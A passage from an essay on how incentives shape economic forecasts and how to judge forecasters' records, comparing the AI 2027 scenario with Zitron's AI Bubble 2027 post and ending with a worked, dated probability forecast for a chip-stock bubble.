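Here *w\** is the base wage, *μ* is the average of the possible outcomes, *f*(*x*) is the chance that *x* is right, *n*(*x*) is the number of people forecasting *x*, and *P* is the value of the publicity. *s* is the employer's emphasis on accuracy, and *b* is its emphasis on publicity.

Forecasters rewarded only for accuracy all forecast the average outcome, while those rewarded only for publicity spread their forecasts in proportion to the true probabilities. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that there is a 5% chance of a crash this year, and those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. Five will predict a crash, although none of them expects one, because a 5% chance of a fifth of the publicity is worth as much as a 95% chance of a ninety-fifth. If the crash comes, those five will look like the only people who understood the economy,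 even though all 100 thought it equally likely.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of American growth forecasts from the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none in both. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, tended to stray furthest from the average, while banks and industrial companies stayed closest. The pattern fits the model, but independent forecasters may also stray further because they are more confident in their own methods.

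*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the consensus is that chip shares will rise 10% next year, and an analyst's private evidence, taken alone, points to a fall of 30%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is their midpoint, a fall of 10%.

In a contest that only the closest forecaster can win, the analyst gains by exaggerating, because fewer rivals will share the prize if the outcome is extreme. In the model, every contestant gives private evidence a weight of 62% instead of 50%, so the analyst predicts a fall of about 15%. But if the analyst wants to seem well informed to an audience that trusts forecasts, staying near the consensus works better, since experts with good information usually end up close to what everyone expected. The analyst then predicts no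 change. Once the audience understands this incentive, it no longer takes exact numbers at face value, and the forecaster gives vaguer forecasts.

Newsletter writers and television guests are closer to the contest, while a central banker is closer to the second case. Alan Greenspan phrased his famous 1996 warning as a question, but he had other reasons to be vague, since a blunt forecast from the head of the Federal Reserve could itself have moved prices.

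Most of the evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen review, including studies of company earnings forecasts, points to exaggeration rather than caution. Gemmi and Valchev (2023) also found in *Biased Surveys* that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to public information. None of this shows that a particular forecaster is insincere, since someone who gains from predicting a crash may also believe one is coming.

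### The record of people who called extreme events

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They supported this with a model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts in the survey data had six, but the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a Californian manufacturer told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. The data covered only three years, according to Warwick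 Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, so the individual examples are weaker evidence than the general argument.

A made-up example illustrates that argument. Suppose 10 out of 100 forecasters are alarmists who predict a crash every year. The other 90 are careful, and each has a 10% chance of predicting a crash in a year that has one and a 1% chance in other years. When a crash comes, all 10 alarmists and about 9 careful forecasters will have predicted it, so more than half of those who were right are alarmists. After a second crash, all 10 alarmists will have predicted both, along with, on average, only about one careful forecaster. Yet if crashes come once in ten years, the alarmists are wrong in 90% of years and the careful forecasters in only about 10%.

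The result depends on how hard crashes are to predict. If the careful forecasters could spot 80% of crashes, 72 of these forecasters would be right about the first one, easily outnumbering the alarmists. Denrell's claim that even two bold successes are more likely a fluke is therefore plausible for share prices, but it doesn't always hold.

A judge who looks only at extreme events can prefer a forecaster who is deliberately wrong. In a simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, adding 2.5 to each of the best possible forecasts raised the average error across all outcomes from 0.64 to 2.51, but lowered it from 1.35 to 1.16 on the highest 5% of outcomes.

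Forecasters can protect themselves from this kind of comparison by publishing a complete record, which lets readers see the misses as well as the hits. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report's own team assigned the grades, and a 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction was.

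### What a bet adds

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong, and it requires two people who disagree to agree on exactly what they are betting on. It can also reveal something about their beliefs, since a person who stakes $1,000 at even odds on a crash, and cares only about winning money, must think the chance of a crash is above 50%.

Few public bettors care only about the money at stake. Someone who thinks the chance of a crash is 30% should expect to lose $400 on a $1,000 bet at even odds that one will happen (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,000). A newsletter writer with that view would still expect to come out ahead if the publicity brought in more than $400 in subscriptions, so making a bet is weak evidence of what the bettor believes. Refusing to bet is also weak evidence, because people may doubt that the other side will pay or may not want to tie up their money for years.

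A bet records only what people believed on the day they made it. Remmelt Ellen, for example, kept to his bet on an AI crash after lowering his estimate of his chance of winning below the break-even point. A bet also usually can't test the diagnosis, because the result depends on whether an event happens by a certain date. Two people who both think AI shares cost twice what they should could bet against each other on whether prices will halve by 2028.

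### *AI 2027* and *AI Bubble 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Zitron accused its authors of being afraid to be specific, called them cowards for using invented company names such as "OpenBrain", and wrote that they "can't even commit to a prediction!" In the same post, he declined to give a strict timeline of his own.

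The scenario in fact contains many predictions with numbers and dates. Two of its authors checked those for 2025 the following February. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, reported these results, among others:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading developer reaches $18 billion of annualized revenue in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
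| The leading developer is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Competitors are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months behind |

The forecasters estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging their 15 numerical predictions directly gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, so they averaged by category instead. The grade for one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, depends on which version of the forecast is used. The graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a corrected version, but at 66% of the pace in the original, which a strict judge would use.

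The invented names do cause a problem, though a smaller one than Zitron suggested. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion of annualized revenue in 2026. OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, but the prediction's success depends on which real company OpenBrain represents. According to the scenario, the name was meant to avoid singling out any company. One reader of the grading post objected that its authors still hadn't said which company they considered the leader. Defining OpenBrain as whichever developer has the highest revenue would have avoided this.

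Because the scenario dated its intermediate steps, its authors could use the errors in the early dates to adjust the later ones. The scenario's final stage starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching it would take about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The same adjustment moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

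They have also changed their forecasts in both directions. Their dates moved later during 2025, and in February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, while Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, has published several dated updates, and its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 moved the dates sharply earlier again. All the update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If it does arrive then, the original scenario will look better and the median of 2029 worse, so a fair record should include both forecasts.

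A judge should apply the same tests to Zitron's post:

| Test | *AI 2027* | *AI Bubble 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Main date | During 2027 | About February 2027, with no strict timeline |
| Steps along the way | Many, with dates and numbers | Many, few with dates or numbers |
| Companies | Invented | Real |
| Probability of the whole story | None in the scenario | None |
| Clear misses so far | Coding score, valuation date, size of the leader's advantage | Anthropic's listing; no CoreWeave collapse after October 2025 |
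| Main claim on 6 December 2026 | Open | Open, but unlikely to be met on time |

Zitron was more specific about companies, and anyone can check whether OpenAI or Anthropic has gone bankrupt. *AI 2027* was much more specific about amounts and dates, so his charge that it made no predictions is wrong. It would also be unfair to demand that every detail of either forecast come true. Even if the 15 numerical predictions in *AI 2027* had been independent and each 80% likely, the chance of all of them coming true would have been 3.5%.

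A detailed forecast can also advance a forecaster's career. Kokotajlo published an earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and OpenAI hired him a year later, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors. The post describes the forecast as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable account of the next four years. That accuracy is some evidence of skill, since the forecast covered many separate developments. But Denrell and Fang's warning applies here too, because few people now read the detailed 2021 forecasts that turned out badly.

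### A model forecast

The analyst who wrote that AI shares would "probably halve before the end of 2027" could publish something like this on 6 December 2026. The numbers are illustrative.

1. There is a 60% chance that chip shares are in a bubble and cost about twice what their earnings can support. If they are, someone who buys the PHLX Semiconductor index today will probably earn less over ten years than from US government bonds.
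2. There are two reasons for thinking so. The companies that buy most of the chips are spending more than they take in, and competition will keep AI developers from earning enough to pay for the chips in the long run.
3. The bubble will have burst if the index closes at least 50% below its highest previous close for 60 trading days in a row. The year of the burst is the year in which that run starts. Nasdaq's published closing levels decide the matter, whatever the cause of the fall.

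The analyst then gives a probability for each year:

| Burst starts in | If there is a bubble | If there is no bubble | Overall | Chance that it was a bubble, if no burst by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (including the rest of December 2026) | 30% | 5% | 20% | 53% |
| 2028 | 20% | 5% | 14% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 5% | 11% | 38% |
| Later or never | 35% | 85% | 55% | |

The overall figures weight the two columns before them by 60% and 40%. For 2027, the result is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. This is below the benchmark of about 28% for a halving, because the fall has to last 60 days and chip shares may not belong with the industries that had doubled. The analyst has had to drop the word "probably", but still thinks a bubble is more likely than not.

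By publishing the last column, which is calculated with Bayes' rule, the analyst commits to lowering the probability that there was a bubble from 60% to 38% if nothing has happened by the end of 2029, unless other evidence has changed it. The analyst can't then say "I was only early" and remain as confident as before.

Some events would change the date but not the diagnosis:

- If lenders refuse to refinance a data center loan of at least $10 billion, the chance that a bubble bursts within a year rises from 30% to 45%. The overall chance rises from 20% to 29%.
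- If OpenAI raises at least $50 billion by going public, chip buyers will have more time. The chance that a bubble bursts within a year falls to 20%, and the overall chance to 14%.

The analyst will withdraw the diagnosis if chip companies' combined earnings double by the end of 2028 while the index is no higher than today. In the earlier example, the $200 share would then earn $10 a year instead of $5, which would justify its price at the same 3% growth. The analyst will also withdraw the diagnosis if both reasons for it fail. That would happen if the largest chip buyers paid for a full year of chips from their own cash flow without cutting their spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic each made a profit for a full year.
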